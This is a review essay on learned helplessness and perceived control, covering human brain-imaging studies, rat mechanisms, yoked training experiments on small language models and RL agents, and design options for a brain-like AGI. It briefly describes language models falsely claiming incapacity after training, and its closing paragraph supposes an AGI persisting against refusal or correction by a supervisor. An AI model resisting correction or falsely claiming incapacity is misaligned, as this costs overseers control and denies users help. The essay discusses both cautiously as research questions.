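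The clearest differences were in the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, on both sides of the brain, and in the front of the left insula, a cortical region active in anxiety and pain. Both responded less in people who could end the shock, with an estimated probability of about 99 per cent or higher that the difference was real. There was moderate evidence of a similar reduction in the amygdala and thalamus. The posterior insula and posterior cingulate cortex responded more in people with control, as did the medial frontal gyrus at a lenient threshold. The rat work would lead us to expect a difference in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, but two sites there showed no convincing one. There was also no convincing difference in the periaqueductal gray or in the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating and so reflects autonomic arousal.

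The bed nucleus result differs from the findings in rats, where this nucleus, which helps excite the raphe, is equally active with and without control. If control reduces its response in people, some of the benefit arises before any signal reaches the raphe. Limbachia and colleagues suggest that the shock is less aversive when a person can end it. The skin conductance result fits the rat work better, because control does not change autonomic activity in male rats either.

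The two groups also differed in more than control. The experimenters told people with control that fast pressing would shorten the shock, but asked their partners to press whenever the wheel moved, as a test of their motor responses. So unlike yoked dogs and rats, the partners never had the experience of trying to escape and failing. They also pressed less often, an average of 132 times compared with 173, though the researchers adjusted for this.

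A second experiment, *Don't stress, it's under control* (2021), did find a prefrontal effect. Every participant experienced both conditions, and a symbol on each trial showed whether the right button press would end the electrical stimulation or the stimulation would stop at random. Stimulation lowered activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, but less so when participants could end it. The insula also responded less on those trials. During uncontrollable stimulation, people with more prefrontal activity felt less helpless. However, the rat account depends on the cortex sending a signal to other regions, and the researchers found no reliable effect of control on how this region's activity was coupled with activity elsewhere.

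These participants did not have to work out when they had control, because the symbols showed them. In *Anticipating control over aversive stimuli is mediated by the medial prefrontal cortex*, Wade-Bohleber, Haugg and colleagues (2021) told participants they had control when they did not. An arrow indicated whether the 25 healthy adults could supposedly influence the length of the next sound, which might be scraping metal or a child laughing. On both kinds of trial, they pressed a button when a rectangle appeared, but pressing it never changed anything.

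The ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the neighbouring rostral anterior cingulate were more active after an arrow that promised control than after one that did not. The ventral striatum, the posterior cingulate cortex and a brainstem area that probably includes dopamine neurons were also more active. The researchers had expected differences in the amygdala and the anterior insula too, but found none. Since no press affected any sound, the prefrontal response must have come from what people expected, not from detecting a link between presses and sounds.

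Earlier brain-imaging studies found results in opposite directions. Wade-Bohleber and colleagues cite one in which control over exposure to feared images or objects was associated with more ventromedial prefrontal activity, and another in which control and predictability were associated with less.

### What control leaves behind in people

People show a partial version of the protection that lasts for weeks in male rats. Hartley, Gorun and colleagues (2014), in *Stressor controllability modulates fear extinction in humans*, randomly assigned people to escapable stress, yoked inescapable stress or no stress. A week later, all the participants learned to fear a signal and then went through extinction, in which the signal comes repeatedly without the unpleasant event until the fear fades. The researchers tested the participants' fear again the next day.

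People who had been able to escape the stress lost their fear more readily, and it did not return on its own the next day. Immunized rats show the same pattern. People who had been unable to escape the stress learned extinction poorly and showed more fear the next day.

The harm in the inescapable group is harder to explain with the rat mechanism than the benefit in the other group. If the human raphe recovers within a few days, as it does in rats, it should not affect learning a week later. Perhaps human receptors recover more slowly. Or people may remember that they could do nothing, and that memory may return when they face another threat in the laboratory. The 1967 theory would predict a lasting effect of this kind.

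*Sense of control buffers against stress* tested whether control over something harmless protects against later stress. In its second online experiment, 201 people played a game in which they tried to stop a spinning wheel at the right moment to win money or avoid losing it. Their version of the game made them feel highly in control. Another 94 people watched relaxing videos. Some of each group then faced the prospect of a stressful social test, while the others did an easy reading task. Reported stress rose about 8 points less on the study's rating scale among those who had played the game (p = 0.012), and it also fell further afterwards.

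The design of *Sense of control buffers against stress* conflated control with reward rate, as the journal noted in its assessment. People who felt more in control were usually also winning more, so winning itself, rather than a belief about control, could have protected them from stress. Feelings of control still predicted stress during the game after the researchers adjusted for win rate. But that adjustment does not solve the problem for the comparison with the videos, which offered neither control nor wins.

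Uncontrollable events can affect thinking as well as mood. According to *Dissociating and linking divergent effects of emotion on cognition*, people who had experienced controllable stress of moderate intensity did better on a Stroop task, which requires naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Uncontrollable or extreme stress made performance worse. People also normally learn, unintentionally, to concentrate harder in places where distracting information is common. In *Context-specific allocation of attentional control in anxiety and uncontrollability*, Bukowski, Vaquero and colleagues (2026) found that participants first exposed to an uncontrollable situation showed no such learning.

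Other studies of whether control over one stressor affects the response to another have had mixed results. *Perceived control as a resilience factor* (Meier, Kollmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which activity patterns in the insula during a second, uncontrollable task indicated whether a person's earlier stressor had been controllable. In another, control over physical stimuli made only marginal differences to the prefrontal cortex's response to social stress.

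### When belief and fact come apart

A rat cannot report whether it thinks the wheel works, so researchers infer its perceived control from its behaviour and neural circuits. In *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions*, Meier, Meine and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked people about their perceived control during a stressor that only some of them could end.

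The final sample was 168 healthy adults, half of them women. On each of 45 trials, shocks and bursts of noise continued for about eight seconds before one of three shapes appeared. For 50 people, pressing the matching arrow key within three quarters of a second ended the trial, and a wrong or late press prolonged it by four seconds. Another 80 got the same instructions, but their key presses had no effect. Their trials lasted as long as the average for a set of ten people who had control, much as the 1967 experiment used group averages for its yoked dogs. The remaining 38 saw the shapes without shocks or noise.

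Objective control made people feel less helpless. It also limited the rise in negative mood, but only among women, and that result depended on how the researchers treated extreme scores. It did not reliably affect depressed mood or anxiety. People with and without control rated the stimulation as equally unpleasant, which counts against the idea that control works in people by making a stressor less aversive.

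The researchers then used a statistical model to group the 130 stressed participants by how their ratings of control changed over the session, ignoring who had control. They found three groups. The table shows how many people from each condition were in each group.

| | Low ratings throughout | Rising ratings | Medium ratings throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys worked | 8 | 21 | 21 |
| Keys did nothing | 42 | 7 | 31 |

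Of the 80 people whose keys did nothing, 38 still felt some control. How much control people felt they had also predicted their feelings after the researchers accounted for whether the keys worked. The group with low ratings felt more helpless than the medium and rising groups. Their depressed mood also rose more than in the medium group, and more than in the rising group, though the second difference was not reliable. Among women, low ratings also went with a larger rise in negative mood. Anxiety did not differ between the groups. The medium and rising groups did not differ on any outcome, although most people in the medium group had no control and most in the rising group did.

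An illusion of control therefore seems to have been as good for mood as actual control. But people weren't assigned their beliefs, so something else about the groups could explain the difference. People with low ratings also received about a quarter of a second more stimulation per trial than the medium group. People rated control and helplessness together after each block of trials, and the two questions are nearly the same, so a close relation between the answers is expected. The result for depressed mood is more informative because it comes from a separate questionnaire.

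The mistaken beliefs were also mostly overestimates of control. The eight people whose keys worked but who felt little control pressed the right key on only 26 per cent of trials, compared with 54 and 63 per cent in the other two groups. They had little control in practice and seem to have known it. The people with illusory control had been told that correct presses would work, so when the shocks went on they could blame their choice of key rather than conclude that the keys did nothing.

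Male rats had control without the benefit only when researchers had interfered with their brains. In people, belief about control can differ from the actual contingency without any interference, and mood follows the belief at least as closely as the contingency. This is a problem for any theory that predicts an animal's reaction from the contingency alone. The Bayesian models allow for a gap between belief and contingency. Evidently, either forty-five trials were too few to correct the prior that the instructions had created, or people were not using the evidence to test it.

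The researchers tried to raise perceived control directly. Before the task, they told half of the 80 people without control that they coped with difficulties better than 90 per cent of others, and asked them to recall their successes. This did not raise their confidence in coping or change any outcome, so the experiment leaves unclear whether changing the belief would change the mood.

The 2026 study by Meier and colleagues suggests that the belief may partly reflect a lasting trait. All 116 participants were men, and they did a version of the task in which no key ever worked. Fitting the statistical model separated them into one group that felt more control and one that felt less. At an earlier appointment, the same men had solved arithmetic and rotation problems in a scanner while a jury criticized them. Those who later felt more control had shown more flexible responses in cortisol, the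 human counterpart of the rat's corticosterone, and in the posterior insula. The key-pressing task cannot have caused these responses, because they came first. The men who felt more control also reported fewer psychosomatic symptoms. A tendency to feel in control may protect people, or it may just be common in people who are already resilient.

### How far the comparison with rats can go

The stressors in these experiments are very mild. In the wheel task by Limbachia and colleagues, half of the shocks lasted less than 1.4 seconds, so participants received roughly half a minute of stimulation in total, at a level they had chosen as unpleasant but not painful. Dogs that received shocks for about that long in total, at a far higher intensity, did not reliably become passive. Human experiments of this kind can show that control matters during mild stress, but no ethical experiment could test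 whether severe stress makes people passive by default.

The human dorsal raphe is also hard to image because it is only a few millimetres across. Wade-Bohleber and colleagues scanned blocks of tissue measuring 2.75 by 2.75 by 4 millimetres and then blurred the images over 8 millimetres, a common practice that merges neighbouring nuclei. Limbachia and colleagues used unblurred data for their 24 regions, but the raphe was not one of them. Even a sharp image could not distinguish serotonin neurons from the cells that inhibit them, so a rise in one and a fall in the other could cancel out.

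There is little chemical evidence that people have the same mechanism. Meier and colleagues (2025) cite an experiment that lowered serotonin in people's brains by depriving them of the amino acid from which it is made. This changed how control affected their emotional reaction to unpleasant noise. The result links serotonin to control in people, but it does not show how the raphe responds to shock.

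It is also uncertain which part of the human cortex corresponds to the rat's prelimbic cortex. Tafet and Ortiz Alonso propose area 32, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. The prefrontal cluster that Wade-Bohleber and colleagues found includes parts of both area 32 and area 10, which lies in front of it. Limbachia and colleagues examined two small spheres, each 5 millimetres in radius and placed using earlier studies, so they could have missed a response nearby. That may be why their exploratory search found a medial frontal site when the spheres showed nothing.

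Sex differences may matter, since control protects male rats but not females, yet few human studies are designed to find them. Limbachia and colleagues recruited equal numbers of women and men but did not include sex in their model of the group difference. The anticipation study had 25 participants, too few to compare women with men. The 2026 study excluded women, partly because the menstrual cycle affects cortisol and partly because including both sexes would have doubled the sample needed.

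The 2025 study tested for sex differences and found nearly the reverse of the rat pattern, with control limiting negative mood only in women. Men's mood worsened less in general, so control had less to prevent. Meier and colleagues add that women and men had shown similar prefrontal responses to control in the group's earlier scans. A sex difference that appears when rats turn a wheel may not appear when people press keys, because a person who has to find the right key among three is probably still acting in a goal-directed way.

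### Liking a choice that brings nothing

All these experiments test whether a brain detects control and what follows when it does. An animal could detect control without valuing it for its own sake. To find out whether people value control for its own sake, an experimenter has to offer it where it brings no other advantage.

In 2011, Leotti and Delgado showed people cues that announced whether they could choose between options or would have to accept a given one. Cues announcing a choice produced more activity in the striatum and connected cortical areas, which also respond to rewards. *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control*, a review Delgado co-wrote, argues from results like this that choice is valuable in itself. The review also reports that people and other animals prefer situations with a choice even when choosing takes more effort and the outcomes are no better. People also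 preferred having a choice in a game where they could only lose money, and their striatal activity was higher before a choice. In another experiment, people performed better when given a choice that was irrelevant to the task, and their ventromedial prefrontal activity after failure was higher when they had chosen.

Wade-Bohleber and colleagues, at a different laboratory, found that the ventral striatum responded to promised control over an unpleasant sound, which supports part of this. But participants who believed the promise had reason to expect a shorter sound, and expecting a better outcome would be enough to activate the striatum. The effect can reverse once a shock arrives. In a standard whole-brain analysis, Limbachia and colleagues found less activity in the caudate and putamen, two parts of the striatum, in people who could end the shock. The striatum also responds to movement and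 surprise, among other things, so its activity alone does not show that a person likes having control.

Behaviour is better evidence, but people may prefer having a choice for more than one reason. The 2019 framework describes a study in which people preferred choosing more strongly when the outcomes of their options differed more. As an invented example, suppose two buttons each give a red or a blue token of equal worth. If one always gives red and the other always blue, the choice of button determines the colour, but if both give each colour half the time, the choice has no effect. A person who likes only the act of choosing should enjoy both situations equally. A stronger preference for the first suggests that people value having an effect on the world, even when the possible outcomes are equally good.

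Experience could also produce this preference. Over a lifetime, having a choice usually leads to better results than having none, so people may have learned to like choices as they learn to like money. Current evidence does not exclude this explanation. Showing that the preference is innate would require subjects who had never benefited from having a choice. It would be nearly impossible to find such people, but researchers might be able to raise animals this way.

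### Whether rats want control

The shock experiments can be explained without a desire for control. A rat could turn the wheel only to stop the pain, and its raphe could quiet as a result, even if the rat did not prefer having control. Likewise, the dogs that kept pressing a useless panel could have wanted relief, the rats that held on to the warm spot could have wanted warmth, and both could have expected effort to bring it.

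The most suggestive evidence that rats want control is that, according to the 2019 framework, dopamine in the nucleus accumbens rises during controllable shock and falls during prolonged uncontrollable shock. The rise could also reflect ordinary reward, since dopamine in this region increases when an animal works for a reward, and the end of a shock is a considerable one. The review describes the rats' efforts to escape as "control-seeking behaviors", but a rat that sought only relief would behave the same way.

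An experimenter could test whether rats value control itself or only the relief it brings by letting them choose between two compartments. In one, turning a wheel ends each shock. In the other, the wheel is disconnected and the shocks last as long as those the rat has recently ended for itself, so it gains no relief by moving there. In both, a tone just before the end of every shock would make relief equally predictable. If a rat still preferred the working wheel despite the effort of turning it, that would show that control has some value for it beyond less pain. Females would be particularly informative, because control does not protect them from the effects of stress. If they also chose the working wheel, that would show that rats can want control even when it doesn't protect them.

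## Yoked experiments on artificial learners

Church argued that differences between animals bias yoked comparisons. Language models avoid this problem because two copies are identical until their training differs. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) gave both copies in each pair the same rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on its answers. That copy later learned a new task faster. Other researchers have described artificial agents as helpless, but they usually designed some of that helplessness into the agents.

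### Two copies of one model

Schulz used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with about 0.6 billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts), of which only 37.7 million could change in the experiment. The model played a text game with two turns, answering A or B at each. Schulz first taught it to answer B and then A. Each copy of the model then played 512 games. After every eight games, a training update made well-rewarded answers more likely.

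The copy with control received a reward with probability 0.9 after answering B then A, and with probability 0.1 after any other sequence, so the contingency was 0.8. Its yoked twin received the same rewards in the same order whatever it answered, so its contingency was 0. Either copy lost 0.2 of a reward for answering B on the first turn, to represent the effort of pressing a panel.

Across eight pairs, the copies with control answered B then A in 4,039 of 4,096 games, while the yoked copies did so in 634. The yoked copies mostly answered A twice, which avoided the penalty, much as the yoked dogs stopped pressing their panels.

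Schulz then kept only the copies' weights, so that neither copy could read a record of its games. Both copies learned a similar game with X and Y in place of A and B, in a separate run of 32 updates for each of the four possible sequences. Schulz measured how far a copy's expected reward, minus the cost, rose above its starting value, averaged over the run.

The copies with control gained more than their twins in all eight pairs, by an average of 4.02 hundredths of a reward, or points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.76 to 5.16). They also learned unpractised sequences faster, so practice on the old sequence does not explain the difference. When the target was X twice or Y twice, they started slightly less likely than their twins to give the right answer, but after four updates they were 9.66 and 12.21 points more likely to. By 16 updates both copies were close to the maximum, so control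 sped up learning but did not improve final performance.

The advantage was 3.02 points when Schulz repeated the experiment from eight other starting models, and 3.90 points in Qwen3-1.7B, a model about three times the size. In those eight models, the advantage nearly vanished when the target was the reverse of the rewarded sequence. All the copies had kept practising that order in a second game, so they already produced it often when the test began.

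### Gain from control or harm from its absence

Schulz also trained reference copies, which practised the second game like all the others but learned nothing from rewards. The table compares the results with those of the 1967 dogs.

| | With control | Yoked | Untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs, mean failures in ten trials | 2.6 | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Model copies, gain above the reference copies in points | 3.81 | 0.56 | 0 |

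The yoked dogs did much worse than untreated dogs, but the yoked copies did about as well as the reference copies (the interval for the difference runs from −0.22 to 1.50). The advantage was therefore mostly a gain from control. Both the 1967 hypothesis and its revision predict that yoked subjects will do worse than untreated ones, so neither fits this result.

Schulz attributes the difference to the copies having no stress response and receiving no shocks, so control had no passivity to suppress. On this view, the copies show a second effect of control that belongs to reward learning itself. Schulz leaves open whether animals show it too. The 1967 dogs did not, but untreated dogs failed so rarely that there was little room for improvement. Rats that had controlled their shocks later held a warm spot longer than unshocked rats, but this was a gain in competing with rivals, not in learning.

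The original theory also predicted that rewards given regardless of behaviour impair later learning. The yoked copies received a reward in about nine games out of ten whatever they did, and showed no measurable harm. However, they also learned to avoid the penalty for answering B, and the benefit from that could have hidden some harm. Their training was also short, and Schulz cites studies in which networks trained for a long time on changing targets lost some of their ability to learn.

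### Control or consistent training

The copies with control practised one sequence almost exclusively, so the practice might have helped them more than the control did. To measure how much of their gain came from practice, Schulz trained another set of copies on the same answers in the same order, but without the game-by-game rewards. These replay copies gained 3.35 points more than the reference copies, about 88% of the 3.81 points that the copies with control had gained.

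In a second experiment, Schulz removed the difference in what the copies practiced by writing all the answers in advance, so both copies in each of 16 pairs trained on the same answers in the same order. In every batch of eight games, two had the answer B then A, and two received a reward. For one copy, the rewards went to the two games with B then A, so the contingency was 1 − 0 = 1. For the other, they went to two games chosen without regard to the answers, so the contingency was 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

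The new task was also less like the old one, with three options and three turns, and the copies learned it from correct examples instead of rewards. The copies whose rewards had depended on their answers gained 8.67 points more than their twins (7.71 to 9.45) and were ahead in all 16 pairs. These points measure the probability of getting the whole sequence right during the first eight updates, so the gain is not comparable with the first experiment's 4.02 points.

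Neither copy in the second experiment chose its answers, so neither had behavioural control in the usual sense of being able to change an outcome. The copies differed only in contingency. Similarly, the helpless dogs that experimenters forced to make the escape response had not chosen the act, but it did end the shock.

The training rule suggests why contingency might matter here. It scores each game by its reward minus the average reward of the other seven games in the batch, then makes answers with positive scores more likely and the rest less likely. With two rewards in eight games, a rewarded game scores 1 − 1/7 = 6/7, and an unrewarded game scores 0 − 2/7 = −2/7. If the rewards always follow the sequence B, A, every update makes that sequence more likely. If they fall at random, a game's average score is 1/4 × 6/7 − 3/4 × 2/7 = 0, so the updates cancel out over time. The rule therefore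 responds to contingency, although no part of the model estimates whether its answers affect the reward.

The later advantage may thus come from 64 updates in the same direction, whatever makes them consistent. Schulz raises this possibility, and the replay copies support it, because they trained on nearly the same answer every time without the rewards. A direct test would add a third copy to the second experiment and train it on B then A by example. If it learned the new task as fast as the copy with contingent rewards, contingency would matter only because it makes training consistent.

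Schulz also examined what had changed inside the copies from the first experiment. A simplified linear model of each copy described its starting answers and how strongly a small change in the weights would move them. Using only the copies' weights before the test, these models predicted advantages of 3.08 to 5.39 points on the four targets. The actual advantages were 3.27 to 5.39. When Schulz made the twins respond equally to changes in the weights but kept their starting answers different, the predicted advantage almost disappeared. Checking the copies' answers before the test would therefore not have revealed the advantage.

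All of this evidence comes from one author's preprint on two small models playing toy games. In the second experiment, all 16 pairs started from the same model, and the rewards reinforced a rule that the model had already learned. Neither experiment used anything like severe or prolonged punishment, so the results do not test whether a machine could become passive by default.

### Agents that researchers call helpless

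Shahid (2026), in *The Agency Circuit*, did use punishment. Simulated agents learned by trial and error to cross a 20-by-20 grid to a goal. A trap zone in the middle penalized every move. Standard agents that entered the trap usually stayed there until the episode ended, as did agents given an extra reward for surprising events.

Shahid's agents learned to rate every move in the trap as bad, including the moves that led out, and so got stuck without being programmed to. But they could have left at any time, and no yoked agent received the same penalties without a way to leave, so the experiment does not show that a lack of control caused the behaviour. It is also unclear how harsh the trap was, because the penalty is 0.1 in the paper's text and 2.0 in a figure.

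Shahid then built an agent modelled on the raphe and the prefrontal cortex. One network outputs a helplessness value h by predicting coming penalties. A second value, c, represents control, and the two combine as follows:

effective helplessness = h × (1 − c)

When effective helplessness exceeds 0.8 inside the trap, the program makes the agent take a "micro-action", and training pushes c towards 1. For example, if h is 0.9 and c is 0, effective helplessness is 0.9, which triggers a micro-action. If c then rises to 0.9, effective helplessness falls to 0.09. Agents with this circuit usually escaped and reached the goal.

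However, c rises after any micro-action, whether or not it achieves anything. A yoked rat that worked this way would gain a sense of control from turning a disconnected wheel. The micro-actions are also random steps up, down, left or right, and the program has access to the trap's location. Extra random movement in the right place may be enough to explain the escapes.

*Evolutionary Recurrent Decision Model in Developing Adaptive and Maladaptive Behaviors* (Hu, 2026) defines "learned helplessness" as an action that agents can choose, in which they refuse to act because every other option looks too costly. Agents that prioritized dominance chose it 15.2 per cent of the time when threats were severe and never when they were weaker, while agents that prioritized nurturing others never chose it. The conditions varied the strength of the threats but not whether agents could control them.

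In 1,000 runs of Hu's simulation with severe threats, 704 agents came to choose helplessness about 20 per cent of the time, and the other 296 hardly ever chose it. Those 296 resemble the third of the shocked dogs that behaved normally. Hu attributes the split to the chance order of early events, whereas Maier and Seligman suspected differences in the dogs' earlier lives.

Prasad (2026), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, separates effects written into the rewards from effects that emerge. The "depression" in this work is a penalty on every step forward, and agents predictably stop moving when the penalty is high. The more informative result is that they did not fully recover when Prasad removed the penalty and continued the training. An agent that stays still does not discover that the penalty is gone. Forward steps made up 20 per cent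 of these agents' actions, compared with 81 per cent in agents that had never faced the penalty.

Prasad found the same problem in agents that had learned to avoid a dangerous route. Adding a reward to that route failed because the agents never took it and so never found the reward. Temporarily penalizing the safe route raised the share that chose the feared route from 20 per cent to at least 90 per cent. The reasoning resembles that behind forcing helpless dogs across the barrier, but Prasad did not try an equivalent treatment on the passive agents. Their passivity also began with a penalty on effort, not with a lack of control.

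*State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to language models. It uses "learned incapacity" explicitly as a metaphor for models that, after training has penalized answers on a topic, say they cannot do things they are able to do. But if refusing avoids the penalty, the model's response changes the outcome, so the contingency is not zero. This is closer to learning to avoid a shock than to learning that nothing helps.

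Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent*, simulated a human helplessness experiment that used noise, with agents based on the language model Llama-3-70B. In the group that did worst, people failed to escape the noise on 50 per cent of trials, compared with 13 and 11 per cent in the other two groups. In the same three groups, agents with added modules for emotion and self-reflection failed on 53, 11 and 7 per cent of trials, and agents without these modules failed on 5, 8 and 5 per cent. The paper's table labels the worst group as the one that could stop the noise beforehand. This contradicts the paper's explanation, so the labels are probably reversed.

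The language model's training data probably also included text about learned helplessness. This alone did not produce the effect, since agents without the added modules did not show it. But the modules may have worked by prompting the model to write what a dejected person would do, in which case the result reflects what people have written about helplessness.

### What a machine model would have to show

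*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes three criteria for deciding when a machine's state is evidence about a psychiatric process in people. It applies them to 43 studies that used psychiatric terms for machines or induced comparable states in them.

| Criterion | What a study must show | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The machine's history changed it, compared with an identical copy without that history | 11 met, 25 partly met, 7 not tested |
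| Alternatives | Only a process shared with people explains the change | 0 met, 15 partly met, 14 not tested, 13 contradicted, 1 not applicable |
| Correspondence | The change matches one theory of the human process and not its rivals | 0 met, 8 partly met, 35 not tested |

The most important alternative explanation for a language model's behavior is that it is continuing familiar text. Schulz and Scheuber propose checking this by asking other models to predict the result. They tested the method on a study in which GPT-4 gave more anxious questionnaire answers after reading stories of trauma and less anxious ones after a relaxation text. Three models from other developers predicted the direction and size of both changes. The original result could therefore reflect either an anxiety-like state or a continuation of the text.

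A forecast does not work when the state comes from training, because there is no text for the other models to read. In that case, Schulz and Scheuber recommend a "told copy", an untrained copy that reads a description of the trained copy's training history. If the told copy changes in the same way as the trained one, the training may have had no more effect than a description would.

None of the 43 studies used either test to rule out extrapolation from training text. The objection did not apply to nine of them, because their machines had never learned from text or because every condition received the same input.

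The correspondence criterion is modeled on a 2005 experiment that silenced the prefrontal cortex of rats with control over the stress, where rival theories of helplessness predicted different results. Three of the 43 studies tested a theory against its rivals, and none was conclusive. The results of one, on disorganized speech in psychosis, matched neither of its two theories alone. Another, on depression, compared symptom counts afterwards instead of deriving each theory's predictions. The third, Schulz's own preprint, had no told copy.

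Training text seems an unlikely explanation of Schulz's result. The rewards reached the copies as changes to their weights, never as words, and it is hard to see how reading about helplessness would speed up learning a game with X and Y. Testing a told copy might not settle this, because under Schulz and Scheuber's rule a negative result counts only if the copy can use what it is told, and a model this small may not be able to. The effect of consistent training is a more serious gap, because it could make a machine learn faster even if the machine has nothing in common with an animal detecting control.

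Shahid's agents learned from penalties, not from text, so extrapolation is not a concern. But Schulz and Scheuber object that Shahid should have compared them with identical agents that had never encountered the trap, rather than with agents of other designs.

The audit used two language models to rate the studies. They agreed on how to classify 41 of the 43, but no human coder checked their ratings. Applying the standard to helplessness also requires assuming that futile effort has the same significance for an agent as inescapable shock has for a rat, which the three criteria do not test.

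When the learner is a language model and the theory is well known, Schulz and Scheuber expect that other models will usually be able to forecast its behaviour. The decisive test would then have to change something inside the machine while keeping its input the same, as the muscimol experiments did in rats. This requires a component that an experimenter can identify and switch off, and current networks rarely have one because they mix many functions in the same weights. Shahid's agent has a control signal that an experimenter could remove, but only because Shahid designed it that way.

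## Keeping, altering or omitting perceived control in a brain-like AGI

A brain-like AGI might be easier to edit than current networks, because people would probably write part of it by hand. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has tried to work out what that part would contain. If perceived control depends on the handwritten part, a designer could keep, alter or omit it with fairly little damage to the rest of the system, but removing it would damage much else if it grows out of general learning.

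### A part that learns and a part that steers

Byrnes first published the post series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* in 2022. He divides the brain into two systems. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and the striatum, starts life with no useful content and learns from experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, contains innate drives and reactions. It sends the Learning Subsystem signals that make pain bad and, for a hungry animal, food good. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* praises his synthesis. The essay's author had earlier proposed that evolution built many specific training signals for different parts of the cortex.

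In *A new version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety" is out!*, Byrnes argues that every human desire, including the desire for justice, comes directly or indirectly from the steering signals. One of his reasons is that learning algorithms do not develop motives by themselves. If MuZero, a program that learns games by planning ahead, always received a reward of zero, it would make random moves forever. A brain-like AGI would have a "reward function slot" in its code, and programmers could put any drive there, including drives that no animal has.

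Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker reject this division and think the cortex contains innate modules. If one of those modules detects control, a designer would have to copy it, whereas in Byrnes's view the ability would develop during training.

Neither Byrnes nor anyone else seems to have applied his picture to behavioural control. His *Valence series* comes closest. It defines valence as the signal that marks a thought as worth pursuing or dropping, and predicts that lowering the valence of every thought would produce something much like depression, but this prediction does not involve control. The mapping that follows is therefore an inference from the rat experiments.

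The dorsal raphe lies in the brainstem, so it belongs to the Steering Subsystem. Prolonged shock weakens its autoreceptors and so changes its sensitivity, but this isn't learning in Byrnes's sense. He points out that ordinary programs also contain values that change, such as a video-game character's health. The prelimbic cortex and dorsomedial striatum belong to the Learning Subsystem. On this mapping, the Learning Subsystem estimates whether actions work, and the Steering Subsystem turns prolonged stress into passivity unless the Learning Subsystem restrains it.

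If the cortex has to learn everything it represents, an innate nucleus needs some way to identify which cortical activity means "my acts work". *The technical alignment problem*, the tenth post of the series, describes circuits that Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, which learn to predict the steering signals a thought will lead to. The prefrontal output to the raphe could be one of these, trained by the ending of shocks to predict relief. If so, predicting relief should quiet the raphe even in a rat with no control.

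Alternatively, the learning algorithm itself might produce a number, such as the difference between the actor's and the spectator's predictions. Evolution could connect this number to the raphe regardless of what any particular animal learns. In both cases a designer could find the connection to the stress response and cut it without understanding the learned content behind it.

### Four functions under one name

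"Perceived control" covers four functions that a designer might want to treat differently:

- estimating whether acts work
- passing the estimate to the stress response
- strengthening that signal for weeks after an experience of control
- wanting control for its own sake

**The estimate.** Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to plan by predicting the results of its possible acts. Such a planner should act whenever the following quantity is positive:

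(P(outcome given the act) − P(outcome without the act)) × value of the outcome − cost of the act

The difference in brackets is the contingency. Suppose the outcome is worth 1, the act carries a penalty of 0.2, and the outcome follows 90 per cent of the time with the act and 10 per cent without it. Acting is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the outcome also follows 90 per cent of the time without the act, acting is worth −0.2. A planner that ignored what happens without the act would act in both cases.

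So the estimate of control is part of planning, and a designer could not remove it without damaging planning. Rats can end shocks by habit, but a habit continues after it stops working. A system without the estimate could still perform practised tasks, but it would do badly when circumstances changed, which is when people would most want a general intelligence.

The case for treating the link to the stress response as a separable part is much stronger. When drugs silenced rats' prefrontal cortex, the rats still turned the wheel but lost the protection that control gives. Untreated female rats also escape well but do not get this protection. The drugs did not act only on the fibres to the raphe, but the link is easier to separate in software. Dong and colleagues could remove the emotion module that their simulated people needed to become helpless, and the language model behind them still worked.

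The link can work without its lasting strengthening. Rats given anisomycin were still protected during the shocks they controlled, but the protection was gone a week later. The strengthening can't occur without the link, because there would be nothing to strengthen. In a machine, the designer could omit the strengthening by fixing the strength of that one connection while the rest of the system went on learning.

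**Wanting control.** No experiment has removed an animal's desire for control while leaving the other functions working, and it is uncertain whether rats have such a desire. *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* links the human preference for choice to "effectance motivation", a proposed basic drive to influence one's surroundings. Byrnes says he does not know whether the genome directly builds in human desires for power and influence. If it does, a designer could leave the drive out of an AGI's reward function. But if people learn to want control because it usually brings rewards, a machine with the same experience could learn to want it too.

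Byrnes's remarks on social drives suggest how precisely a designer could make such an edit. In *Two paths forward*, the twelfth post, he argues that human social instincts are at least partly modular. He thinks separate circuits underlie compassion for friends and pleasure at an enemy's suffering, so a designer could strengthen the first and turn off the second. But he expects side effects and warns that some good and bad drives may be impossible to separate.

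### What each design would do under stress

The invented model of the raphe, r = (D − C) / (1 + b) with D = 8 and b = 3, makes the options easier to compare. Inhibition from the cortex is C = 6ω, where ω is perceived control on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose an accurate estimate of ω is 0.9 when actions work and 0.1 when they don't. In the AGI, release (r) stands for the strength of whatever passive response the designer has built in.

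| Design | Closest animal counterpart | Release when acts work | Release when acts fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all four functions | Untreated male rats | 0.65 | 1.85 |
| Fix perceived control at 0.9 | Rats without control given picrotoxin | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Cut the link | Escape rats given muscimol, untreated female rats | 2 | 2 |
| Remove the passive response | Rats with a lesioned raphe | 0 | 0 |

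### Keeping it

There is no obvious obstacle to copying the brain's whole mechanism for perceived control into an AGI. Byrnes thinks programmers could write virtual versions of hormonal signals if intelligence turned out to need them, and the raphe's serotonin signal would be no harder to copy in principle. An AGI with this mechanism should work steadily on problems it can affect and withdraw after severe stress it cannot control.

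The main risk comes from the lasting effects of having had control. Rats that had controlled their shocks later held a warm spot longer than their rivals, and dogs that had learned to escape kept pressing a panel that did nothing. An AGI might persist in the same way when refused permission or corrected by a supervisor, if it experienced these events as aversive. The evidence for this is weak, since neither the rats nor the dogs were defying an instruction.

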